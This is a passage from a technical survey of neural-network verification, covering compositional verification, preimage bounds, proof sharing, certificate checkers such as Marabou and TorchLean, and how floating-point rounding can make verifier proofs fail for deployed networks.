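Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks that process small colour photographs, with 20 robustness properties for each. Four were ResNets, which are image classifiers with skip connections. The other three were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and then reconstruct it. For the VAEs, each property limits how much the reconstruction can differ from the original image when the input changes slightly. Each attempt had up to an hour on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The table gives the number of properties proved, with NeuralSAT as the verifier inside CoVeNN.

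| Network | Neurons | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, steps 1–3 only | Full CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 43,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 283,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 627,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 700,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 1,032,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
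| **Total (of 140)** | | **11** | **14** | **45** | **95** |

NeuralSAT alone proved 14 properties. CoVeNN proved 45 by cutting the networks into parts, and 95 when it also tightened the boxes. Nearly all the proofs for the VAEs depended on the tightening, but the largest ResNet, which had to be cut into three parts, gained nothing from it.

The factor of seven partly reflects the choice of networks. Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for problems beyond the reach of existing verifiers, and enlarged a ResNet from the annual competition for this purpose. In a separate test with ten properties per network, they measured memory use as the number of residual blocks grew. (A residual block is a small group of layers with its own skip connection.)

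| Residual blocks | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 proved | 6 proved | 6 proved |
| 6 | 5 proved | 5 proved | 5 proved |
| 9 | 8 proved | 9 proved | 9 proved |
| 12 | out of memory | out of memory | 7 proved |
| 18 | out of memory | out of memory | 8 proved |
| 36 | out of memory | out of memory | 6 proved |

CoVeNN had no advantage over NeuralSAT on networks with up to nine blocks. Its advantage begins where the other tools run out of memory, which would happen at a higher block count on a larger GPU.

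CoVeNN proved 59 properties instead of 95 when it used α,β-CROWN as its verifier. Nearly all of the difference was on the VAEs, which use a type of layer that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations don't support. The number of neurons tightened per round had a smaller effect. CoVeNN proved 83 properties with 64 neurons, 95 with 128, and at most 92 with 256, because checking more candidates takes longer.

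Other methods reduce memory use without cutting the network, so they avoid losing precision at the cuts. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divide the data between several GPUs. Scepter, the verifier in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), had lower peak GPU memory than auto_LiRPA by an average factor of 1.32. If memory grows in proportion to depth, the deepest ResNets here would need a much larger reduction.

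### Working backwards from the output

CoVeNN passes constraints from the inputs to the output. A verifier can also assume that the output violates the property and work out what this implies for earlier layers. If the implications contradict each other, no violation exists.

In the running example, a violation of y ≤ 2.5 means a1 + a2 > 2.5. Since a2 is at most 2, a1 must be greater than 0.5, so the first ReLU is active. By the same argument, the second is active too. Then y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. This contradicts y > 2.5, so the property holds. The proof used no forward bounds on a1 and a2 beyond the box, which by itself gave only y ≤ 4.

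INVPROP, which Kotha, Brix and colleagues introduced in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), automates this kind of reasoning with linear bounds. It includes the assumed violation by means of a multiplier γ, much as β-CROWN does with split conditions. For example, every violating input makes 2.5 − y negative, so for any γ that is at least 0,

x1 ≥ x1 + γ·(2.5 − y) ≥ x1 + γ·(0.5 − x1).

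The second step uses the linear bound y ≤ x1 + 2. With γ = 0, the formula gives only x1 ≥ −1. With γ = 1, it gives x1 ≥ 0.5, the same restriction that Clip-and-Verify produces. As before, a second round of bounds then gives y ≤ 2.4, which rules out the violation.

A constraint on any layer can now depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so a single pass through the network isn't enough. INVPROP goes back over the layers repeatedly, using the best bounds found so far. If it refines every layer, the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth. Kotha and colleagues therefore applied INVPROP only to the last two hidden layers of their largest network, an object detector with 167,000 neurons. Of 116 difficult properties for this network, α,β-CROWN proved 48 without INVPROP and 54 with it. Across four networks that classify digits, INVPROP raised the number proved from 149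 to 154 out of 200.

The gains were much larger for a different question: which inputs can lead to a given set of outputs? This set of inputs is called a preimage. For a system steered by a neural network, it might contain all starting positions and speeds that end in a collision. Kotha and colleagues enclosed the states from which a simple simulated system would hit an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP's region had about 1.5 times the volume of the true one, while the best earlier method's region had about 4,000 times the volume. (They estimated these volumes by sampling, but the proof that the region contains every dangerous state doesn't depend on the estimate.)

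Finding preimages is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, attribute the limited scale of provable methods to this hardness. Their method gives statistical guarantees instead of proofs.

### Patterns of active neurons

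A contract can also specify which ReLUs are active without limiting how large their outputs are. In the running example, suppose x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0, and we want to prove y > 0. These bounds guarantee that the first ReLU is active, and whenever it is active, y is positive. The pattern "first ReLU active" therefore connects the two halves of the proof. The pattern isn't enough to prove an upper limit such as y ≤ 2.5, because an active ReLU can have any positive output.

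In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues found such patterns from data. They ran an ACAS Xu network on 384,221 inputs, recorded which neurons were active, and trained decision trees to predict the network's advice from these records. Each path through a tree suggests a pattern. They then used Reluplex to check whether the pattern implied the advice.

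One of their properties is that the network advises "clear of conflict" throughout a certain region where the intruder is distant. Reluplex took about 31 minutes to prove this directly. Using a pattern in the fifth of the six hidden layers reduced the time to 7 minutes, with 5 spent proving that the pattern implies the advice and 2 proving that every input in the region follows the pattern. The researchers had to fix the state of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons to make the proof work.

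A pattern that covers only some inputs isn't a valid contract for all of them. Reluplex had timed out after 12 hours on a property with a larger region, and the best pattern for that property covered 5,276 of 7,618 sample inputs. The researchers therefore divided the region into many smaller cases and checked them in parallel. They finished the cases based on the pattern in an hour, and the longest of the remaining checks took 2 hours and 10 minutes. These times don't measure the proof's total computing time, because many checks ran at once.

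### Sharing a proof between inputs

Once a verifier has proved that every point satisfying a constraint at some layer leads to an acceptable output, it can reuse this proof for other input sets. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, call such a constraint a template. For a new input set, the verifier computes bounds only up to the template's layer. If the bounds lie inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Otherwise, it continues as usual.

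The condition that a1 and a2 are each at most 1.25 is a template for proving y ≤ 2.5. It fails as a contract for the whole square, but it works for smaller input sets. If x1 is between 0 and 0.5 and x2 is between −0.5 and 0.5, then a1 and a2 are each at most 1, which satisfies the condition, so y ≤ 2.5.

Fischer and colleagues proved that this method is sound if every point in the template leads to an acceptable output and the verifier computes sound bounds up to that layer. It doesn't matter how the template was found or whether the original and new input sets are similar. On a five-layer digit classifier, they compared small changes to every pixel (up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) with arbitrary changes to a 2 × 2 pixel patch. Although neither input set contains the other, the bounds for the patch lay inside the bounds for the small changes in 61% of cases after the first layer and 83%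 after the fifth. One reason for the increase is that bounds become looser with depth, which makes it easier for one set to contain another.

Matches in late layers save little time, however. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, model the running time with templates, relative to the time without them, as

1 + overhead − ρ·(L − k)/L,

where L is the number of layers, k is the template's layer, and ρ is the share of input sets that match. The overhead comes from building the templates and comparing bounds with them. In a seven-layer network, an 80% match rate at layer 2 saves 57% of the time before overhead, while a 95% match rate at layer 6 saves only 14%.

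Unstable neurons also limit how many input sets one template can usefully cover. A neuron that is unstable for one input set is unstable in any template that contains that set's bounds. A template that covers many input sets with different unstable neurons therefore requires relaxing many ReLUs, which may make it too loose to prove the property. In Das and colleagues' tests, templates at fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times as fast, but up to 14% slower when few input sets matched. Their tool, FastCert, first tries 200 input sets per image to estimate how often templates would match, and uses templates only where the estimate predicts a speedup. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed-layer method.

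### Reuse after a change

Contracts also show which parts of an old proof remain valid after an engineer changes the problem:

| Change | What the verifier must prove again |
|---|---|
| new input set | that the first block still meets its guarantee |
| new weights in one block | the contract for that block |
| new output condition | that the final block's guarantee implies it |
| new weights in every block | every contract |

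If a block no longer meets its old guarantee, the verifier has to find a weaker one and check it against the next block. Cheng and Yan's enlarged input set, an example of the first row, required them to recheck only the first two layers.

Suppose training changes the output of the running example to y = 1.1·a1 + 0.9·a2. The first block is unchanged, so a1 and a2 are still non-negative and add up to at most 2. The new output is therefore at most 2.2, and y ≤ 2.5 still holds.

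If training instead changes the first layer to z1 = 1.1·x1 + x2, a1 can reach 2.1, which breaks the guarantee a1 + a2 ≤ 2. The looser guarantee a1 + a2 ≤ 2.5 still holds and is enough to prove the property for the original output formula. A contract meant for reuse should therefore leave some slack. Template methods do this by loosening the constraint as far as they can while still verifying the rest of the network.

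A verifier can reuse a constraint found under an extra assumption only where that assumption holds. For example, INVPROP's conclusion x1 ≥ 0.5 applies only to inputs that violate y ≤ 2.5, so a verifier can't apply it to all inputs or use it to prove a stricter limit such as y ≤ 2.2. Bounds from one case of a split likewise apply only to that case.

When every weight changes slightly, as when engineers round them to save memory, none of the old contracts is guaranteed to hold. The old constraints can still be good candidates for the new network. Das and colleagues describe earlier work by Ugare and others that adapts templates from one network to approximate versions of it, so that several proofs share the computation needed to find them.

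## How can a certificate be checked without trusting the verifier?

A separate program, the proof checker, can read the network, the property and the certificate, and check every recorded step with simple arithmetic. If all the steps pass, the property holds, even if the verifier that found them has bugs. A checker can be much simpler than a verifier because it doesn't have to search. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer write in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and that bugs are inevitable. Few users will read that much code, and sometimes an AI system wrote it. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

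### Why "refuted" is easier to check than "proved"

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but computers round their results, so the competition needed detailed rules for the check. In 2026 the organisers ran each submitted input in one fixed software environment and required it to satisfy the input conditions exactly. Ladner and colleagues explain that some inputs violated the output condition only when the organisers allowed an error of up to 0.0001. The tools that found these inputs received full points, but the organisers didn't use the inputs to penalise tools that had answered "unsat".

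An "unsat" answer is a claim about every input, so no single run of the network can confirm it. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means a "yes" answer always has short, easily checked evidence, but nobody knows whether a "no" answer always does. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) points out that a method that gave a short proof for every true property would settle a major open problem by showing that NP equals coNP. Researchers therefore settle for proofs that may be very long but whose individual steps are easy to check.

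### Farkas' lemma

Most of these steps rely on Farkas' lemma, a century-old result about linear inequalities. Write a list of inequalities as A·v ≤ b, where v contains the unknowns. The lemma states that exactly one of the following is true:

- some v satisfies all the inequalities;
- there are multipliers λ, none of them negative, such that λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

If the inequalities contradict each other, we can multiply each by some nonnegative number and add them up so that all the unknowns cancel and the result is plainly false, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. An equation counts as two opposite inequalities, so its multiplier may be negative.

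To prove y ≤ 3.5 in the running example, we assume it is false and look for a contradiction. The lemma uses "≤", so we assume y ≥ 3.5 instead of y > 3.5. This is safe because a contradiction then rules out y = 3.5 as well as every violation.

| Constraint | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| a1 − z1/2 ≤ 1 | upper line for the first ReLU | 1 |
| a2 − z2/2 ≤ 1 | upper line for the second ReLU | 1 |
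| x1 ≤ 1 | input set | 1 |
| z1 − x1 − x2 = 0 | first layer | ½ |
| z2 − x1 + x2 = 0 | first layer | ½ |
| y − a1 − a2 = 0 | last layer | 1 |
| −y ≤ −3.5 | assumed violation | 1 |

The first six rows add up to y ≤ 3. Adding the last row gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so no violation exists. The certificate for this step is just the column of multipliers. To check it, we confirm that the multipliers of the inequalities aren't negative, that every unknown cancels, and that the right-hand sides add up to a negative number.

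The checker relies only on the easy half of the lemma, which says that if some v satisfied all the constraints, it would also satisfy their sum, and no v can. The harder half guarantees that a certificate exists whenever the linear constraints contradict each other. A verifier that uses backward substitution finds suitable multipliers during the substitution, because each time it replaces a neuron with a line, it adds a multiple of that line's inequality.

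By the lemma, no multipliers can prove y ≤ 2.5 from the same constraints, because the triangles allow y = 3 at the input (1, 0) and the constraints therefore don't contradict each other.

The certificate must also prove the hidden bounds on z1 and z2, because the upper lines depend on them. Checking the sum alone would not catch the false bounds −1.5 and 1.5 from the earlier example, since the addition would still be correct. To prove z1 ≤ 2, the certificate adds x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and z1 = x1 + x2. No valid proof of z1 ≤ 1.5 exists, because that bound is false.

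### Proof trees

When a verifier splits a problem into cases, each case needs its own certificate. Isac and colleagues arrange these certificates in a proof tree. The root holds the original problem, each branching point is a split on one ReLU, and each leaf holds multipliers that show its case is impossible. They built this method into Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

Marabou uses a more compact form of Farkas' lemma. It writes the network as equations and gives every variable a lower and an upper bound. A leaf contains one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results to get a new equation, c1·v1 + c2·v2 + … = 0. It then calculates the largest value the left side can have within the bounds. If this value is negative, the equation has no solution within the bounds.

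We can turn the earlier three-case proof that y ≤ 2.5 into a tree with three leaves. We first split on z1, then split the case z1 ≥ 0 on z2. The violation is y ≥ 2.5.

| Leaf | Equations to add, each with multiplier 1 | Sum | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0, a1 = 0 | a1 + a2 − y = 0 | a1 + a2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 − z1 = 0, x1 − x2 − z2 = 0, z1 − a1 = 0, z2 − a2 = 0, a1 + a2 − y = 0 | 2·x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
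| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0, a2 = 0 | x1 + x2 − z1 = 0, z1 − a1 = 0, a1 + a2 − y = 0 | x1 + x2 + a2 − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The first leaf uses the bound a2 ≤ 2, which doesn't follow from the equations alone and so requires a lemma. The equation z2 = x1 − x2 gives z2 ≤ 2, and a ReLU whose input is at most 2 has an output of at most 2. Marabou stores such a lemma with the multipliers that establish z2 ≤ 2 and the name of the ReLU rule.

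The checker walks through the tree and tests the following:

1. The root matches the network and the property that the user asked about.
2. At each split, the branches cover both states of a ReLU that is in the network.
3. Each branch adds only the equations and bounds that belong to its case. An active ReLU adds a = z and z ≥ 0, while an inactive one adds a = 0 and z ≤ 0.
4. Each lemma uses a rule from an agreed list, and its multipliers establish the bound that the rule starts from.
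5. At each leaf, the multipliers give an equation whose left side is always negative.

If a verifier omits a case, its certificate fails the second test. The checker needs no division, which helps limit rounding errors, and it does not have to choose which ReLU to split on next.

### The cost of producing proofs

A verifier may tighten thousands of bounds before reaching a contradiction, and storing a separate proof for each would use too much memory. Marabou keeps two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When a new bound depends on a tightened one, Marabou combines their lists, so that each list can be used to derive its bound directly from the bounds the verifier started with. For example, when the first ReLU is active, z1 ≤ 2 is derived using the equation for z1. The list for a1 ≤ 2 combines that equation with a1 =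 z1, giving a1 = x1 + x2. With n variables and m equations, the lists contain at most 2·n·m numbers in total.

In 2022, Isac and colleagues tested this on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with four properties each. Marabou reported "unsat" for 113 of the 180 problems, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 proofs, so the other 97 proofs passed completely.

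A rejected leaf can mean that the property is false or only that rounding errors made the multipliers wrong. To find out which, the researchers passed all 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic conditions (an SMT solver). It confirmed each one in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right even though some of its proofs were flawed. SMT solvers are usually far too slow to verify a whole network, but a single leaf is a much smaller problem.

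Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The true overhead may be higher, because the researchers had switched off several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods that didn't yet support proofs. Preprocessing ran before proof production began, so the proofs didn't cover it.

### Making proofs smaller

Proofs can still outgrow the available memory. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran the proof-producing version of Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu problems with 16 GB of memory, and it ran out on 57 of them. Marabou records each lemma as soon as it is derived, although the final contradiction may not use it.

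They remove lemmas in two steps. First, they work backwards from the contradiction at each leaf and keep only the lemmas it depends on, directly or through other lemmas. In the tree for y ≤ 2.5, they would remove the lemma a1 ≤ 2 because no leaf's contradiction depends on it.

Second, they look for lemmas that a proof uses but doesn't need. Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 3.5 in the case z1 ≤ 0, and the verifier has tightened an initial bound a2 ≤ 3 to a2 ≤ 2. The largest value of a1 + a2 − y is then 0 + 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. With the initial bound it would be −0.5, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need the lemma. The algorithm starts with the lemmas that contribute least, which lets it remove as many as possible from each list of multipliers.

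The table shows averages for the problems that all versions solved. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas, each of which has its own list of multipliers.

| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s | +10.7% |
| control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | +6.9% |
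| handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +23.9% |
| wine types | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.9% |
| robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +5.4% |
| sentences | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +1.7% |

Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. For the digit classifier, which has seven layers of 250 ReLUs, finding an original proof took 1,278 seconds and checking it took 1,633. After minimisation, checking took about a sixth as long.

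Saving memory also let Marabou finish more problems. On ACAS Xu, the first step alone eliminated all 57 memory failures and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107, though 29 problems now reached the five-hour time limit. Adding the second step made the proofs even smaller, but Marabou then proved only 104 properties.

The six benchmarks include every competition benchmark on which proof-producing Marabou runs reasonably well, and their networks are all small, with at most a few thousand neurons. Marabou's proofs also don't yet support methods such as DeepPoly, which would require proofs for their linear relaxations.

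### Checkers with their own proof

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so a user still has to trust its code and its rounding. A later checker for the same kind of proof runs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Its developers used the theorem prover to show that the checker is right whenever it accepts a proof.

As of late 2025, this checker did not yet support bound-tightening lemmas, which Isac and colleagues left to future work. It therefore can't check the three-leaf tree above, whose first leaf needs the lemma a2 ≤ 2. The verifier could avoid the lemma by also splitting that leaf on z2, but the tree would then have all four cases again. In a larger network, avoiding lemmas could add an enormous number of cases.

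### Leaving more work to the checker

A proof can be shorter if the checker computes more. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's format, the activation pattern tree proof (APTP), records the tree of ReLU states, and the checker must show that each leaf is impossible. The proof of y ≤ 2.5 would contain the three cases but no multipliers. NeuralSAT and other verifiers that split on ReLUs can produce such trees, even if they compute bounds in different ways.

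The drawback is that the checker has to solve an optimisation problem at every leaf. If it calls an outside solver, users have to trust that solver too, unless the solver returns multipliers that the checker can test.

### Proving a smaller network instead

Another way to shorten a proof is to replace the network with a smaller one. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a proof in two parts. One part shows that the smaller network satisfies the property. The other shows that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original network, so the original satisfies the property too.

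Their method removes neurons with similar bounds and adds an interval to the next layer to make up for them. Suppose the running example had a third hidden neuron, a3, that always stays between 0 and 0.2, and the network's output were y = a1 + a2 + a3. We could remove a3 and let the output be a1 + a2 plus any number from 0 to 0.2. The triangles then give y ≤ 3.2, which proves y ≤ 3.5 for both networks. To confirm the replacement, a checker tests that a3 stays in its range, that the interval equals this range times a3's output weight, and that the other weights haven't changed.

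In one of the paper's examples, three neurons with the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 0 and 0.09 to 0.11 have output weights of 1, 1 and −5. An interval from −0.55 to −0.45 replaces all three neurons.

Removing neurons can make the bounds too loose. For example, replacing a2 in the original running example with the interval from 0 to 2 would bring us back to y ≤ 4. When this happens, the method restores some detail and tries again. It produces a proof only after an ordinary verifier has succeeded on the smaller network, which avoids wasting time on proofs that would fail. Elboher and colleagues describe how to combine this method with Marabou and the verifier CORA. They expect smaller proofs, but had not yet implemented or tested the combination.

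### Proving a rule once for all networks

The methods so far check a separate certificate for every property. The alternative is to prove in advance that a verifier's bounding rules are sound. One proof per rule then covers every network, by the local soundness argument.

ConstraintFlow is a small programming language for writing such rules so that software can prove them. Singh, Sarita and colleagues' work on verifying certifiers, which supplied the definition of local soundness used earlier, belongs to the same project. Their method turns the soundness of a rule into a question for an SMT solver. For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the question is whether there are numbers l, z and u such that

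l < 0 < u, l ≤ z ≤ u and ReLU(z) > u·(z − l)/(u − l).

If the solver proves that no such numbers exist, the rule is sound for every unstable ReLU in every network. If the rule is wrong, the solver can return a counterexample, such as l = −3, u = −1 and z = −2 for the faulty rule (0, u) discussed earlier.

Once someone has proved a rule correct, using it adds no computation to later runs and produces no large files. But the proof applies to the rule as written in ConstraintFlow, so a separate program that implements the same rule may still contain errors.

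| Error | Does checking each certificate catch it? | Does proving the rules once catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| a rule is mathematically wrong | yes, whenever it produces an invalid step | yes |
| the rule is right but the program is wrong | yes, whenever it produces an invalid step | no |
| the verifier loses a case after a split | yes | no |
| the user supplies the wrong network or property | no | no |

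The first column assumes that the checker doesn't share the verifier's mistake. For example, a checker that recomputed bounds with auto_LiRPA would have accepted that library's faulty bounds for average pooling.

### TorchLean

TorchLean combines the two approaches. George and colleagues prove bounding rules in Lean, and also provide a checker, written in Lean, for certificates from outside tools. For certificates from verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, the format contains:

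- interval bounds for every pre-activation;
- linear bounds for every node of the computation graph;
- the slope α of the lower line for each unstable ReLU;
- optionally, a list of ReLUs that the current case fixes as active or inactive.

To prove y ≤ 3.5, the certificate would bound z1 and z2 between −2 and 2, record a slope such as α = 0 for each ReLU, and include the linear bound y ≤ x1 + 2. The checker goes through the graph in order, uses the recorded slopes to recompute or test the bounds at each node, and accepts only if they agree with the certificate and imply the property. Because the checker repeats this calculation, the certificate doesn't need Farkas multipliers. The computationally heavy search for good slopes runs outside Lean.

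George and colleagues tried TorchLean on 30 properties of handwritten-digit classifiers, in the format of the annual competition.

| Method | Where it ran | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| interval bounds | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| linear bounds | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| linear bounds with optimised slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| linear bounds with optimised slopes | external tool, on a processor | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
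| linear bounds with optimised slopes | external tool, on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The external tool proved more than twice as many properties, but its results count as checked only after the Lean checker has replayed the tool's bounds. The 13 results therefore require the same trust as any other verifier's answers.

In a second test, on 8 × 8 pixel images of digits, the classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of the 360 against changes of up to 0.02 per feature. Checking took 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. This problem was much easier because the classifier was a single linear layer with no ReLUs, so the worst case follows directly from the signs of the weights. The test therefore shows that the certificate pipeline works, but not that it can handle difficult networks.

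### What Lean's kernel proves

Lean has a kernel, a small program that checks every mathematical proof written in the language. The kernel doesn't automatically check the results of programs written in Lean. In the 30-property test, the checker replayed the bounds with Lean's fast floating-point numbers. The kernel has no access to how these operations work, so it can't confirm the result of a calculation that uses them. Even the results for the six properties in the table therefore come from running a program, although much of the theory behind that program has a kernel-checked proof.

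| Part of TorchLean | What supports it |
|---|---|
| meaning of the network graph | definitions checked by the kernel |
| interval and linear bounding rules | kernel-checked proofs for a selected set of operations |
| translation of a TorchLean model into a graph | a kernel-checked proof for a restricted class of models |
| running the checker on a particular certificate | ordinary program execution |
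| conversion of competition files for use in Lean | a Python script |
| GPU code | tests or stated assumptions |

TorchLean also includes a model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that can be used in proofs the kernel checks, but it is very slow. In an experiment on designing a neural controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with this model, roughly 80,000 times as long. A checker could instead use exact fractions. The multipliers in the running example are all fractions, so a checker could add them without rounding. Elboher and colleagues likewise suggest arbitrarily precise arithmetic for their checker, though they accept that it would be slower.

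### What users still have to trust

A checker removes the need to trust the search, the choice of splits, the optimisation of slopes and the GPU code that carries them out. A user still relies on the following:

- **The problem description.** The network and the property given to the checker must be the intended ones, including any preprocessing.
- **The list of accepted rules.** If the checker accepts an unsound ReLU rule, it will accept unsound lemmas. A proof of each rule removes this risk.
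- **The checker's program.** Someone has to test it or prove it correct, as Imandra's developers and users can do within that system. A proved checker in turn depends on the theorem prover and the compiler.
- **The checker's arithmetic.** A sum that comes out slightly below zero in floating-point arithmetic may really be zero or positive.
- **The match with the deployed network.** Most certificates describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the one that runs.

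Mandatory proofs are still a long-term goal of the annual competition, so a wrong "unsat" answer is penalised only if someone finds a counterexample. To require proofs, the organisers would first need a format that suits very different verifiers. Marabou's format handles splits and linear equations but not yet the linear relaxations that many leading tools use. TorchLean's format handles these relaxations, but TorchLean doesn't yet include a full branch-and-bound verifier. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses linear relaxations, branch-and-bound and cutting planes, so its proofs would need rules for all three.

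## Does a proof in exact arithmetic hold for the network that runs?

Most certificates assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation, so the proof does not automatically hold for it. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output by a tiny amount, less than the slack in the certificate. But a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, and researchers have built networks in which rounding changes nearly every answer.

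### How rounding changes a sum

Most neural networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000001 apart. Near 100,000,000 they are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. The order of addition then matters:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the running example, rounding is harmless. Rounding changes the result of an addition by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) of its size. The values z1 and z2 are never larger than 2, so each is off by at most 2u. The ReLUs add no error, and the last addition adds about 2u. The computed y is at most about 2 + 6u, or 2.0000004, so both y ≤ 2.5 and y ≤ 3.5 still hold.

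Now suppose the last layer computes y = ((a1 + 50,000,004) + a2) − 50,000,004. In exact arithmetic the constants cancel, so the proof of y ≤ 2 still holds. At the input (1, 1), a1 is 2 and a2 is 0. The first sum is 50,000,006, but representable numbers of this size are 4 apart. The sum lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 50,000,008. Subtracting 50,000,004 then gives an output of 4, which violates both properties.

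Rounding can also break a bounding rule, such as the interval rule for functions that never decrease. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic, where the result falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. An upper limit computed at the second point would be too low for the first.

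### Two places where rounding matters

A verifier also rounds, so its bounds may be wrong even for the exact network. The deployed network's outputs may also differ from those of the exact one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact network, and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed network can produce. Theoretical soundness isn't enough in the example with 50,000,004, because a verifier that made no rounding errors would still prove y ≤ 2.

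In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding inside MIPVerify, a verifier that passes the problem to a general optimisation solver. They added a hidden switch to a classifier of handwritten digits. The switch makes the network report the wrong digit when one corner pixel is slightly brighter than usual. Each pixel was allowed to change by up to 0.1, and a change of 0.05 is enough to trip the switch, so no image was robust. But MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% of the test images were vulnerable, the same figure as for the original network.

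The switch depends on a sum of very large numbers and a small one, and the solver added them in an order that lost the small one. An exact calculation would have exposed the switch. A simpler defence, changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, also exposed it. These changes left the accuracy the same and permanently disabled the switch about half the time. In a perturbed network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images.

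### Networks that nobody tampered with

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, also attacked MIPVerify, but without changing the network's weights. They started from images that the verifier had proved robust and dimmed each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched near the dimmed image for one that the running network would misclassify. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of convolution, the sliding weighted sum used in image networks.

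| Implementation | Digits: false proofs out of 32 | Colour photographs: false proofs out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

They refuted 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of them. They dimmed the images to remove almost all the slack, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary images.

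CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection against false proofs. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so it produced no false proofs for the dimmed images. It did produce false proofs for a network whose weights Jia and Rinard had designed to cause them. CROWN merges layers whose ReLUs are always active into one formula, and the merged formula rounds differently from the separate layers.

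Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked how often rounding matters for input changes of the size people certify. The test used a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and that its developers had proved correct for networks run in exact arithmetic. It computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input moves. If the winning class leads every other by more than L·ε, every input within distance ε gets the same result.

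| Networks and inputs | Distance ε | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|
| naturally trained, specially constructed inputs | about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 | at least 30 per network |
| naturally trained, ordinary test images | 0.141 to 0.3 | none |
| altered weights, ordinary test images | 0.141 to 0.3 | 24, 204 and 370 on the three networks |

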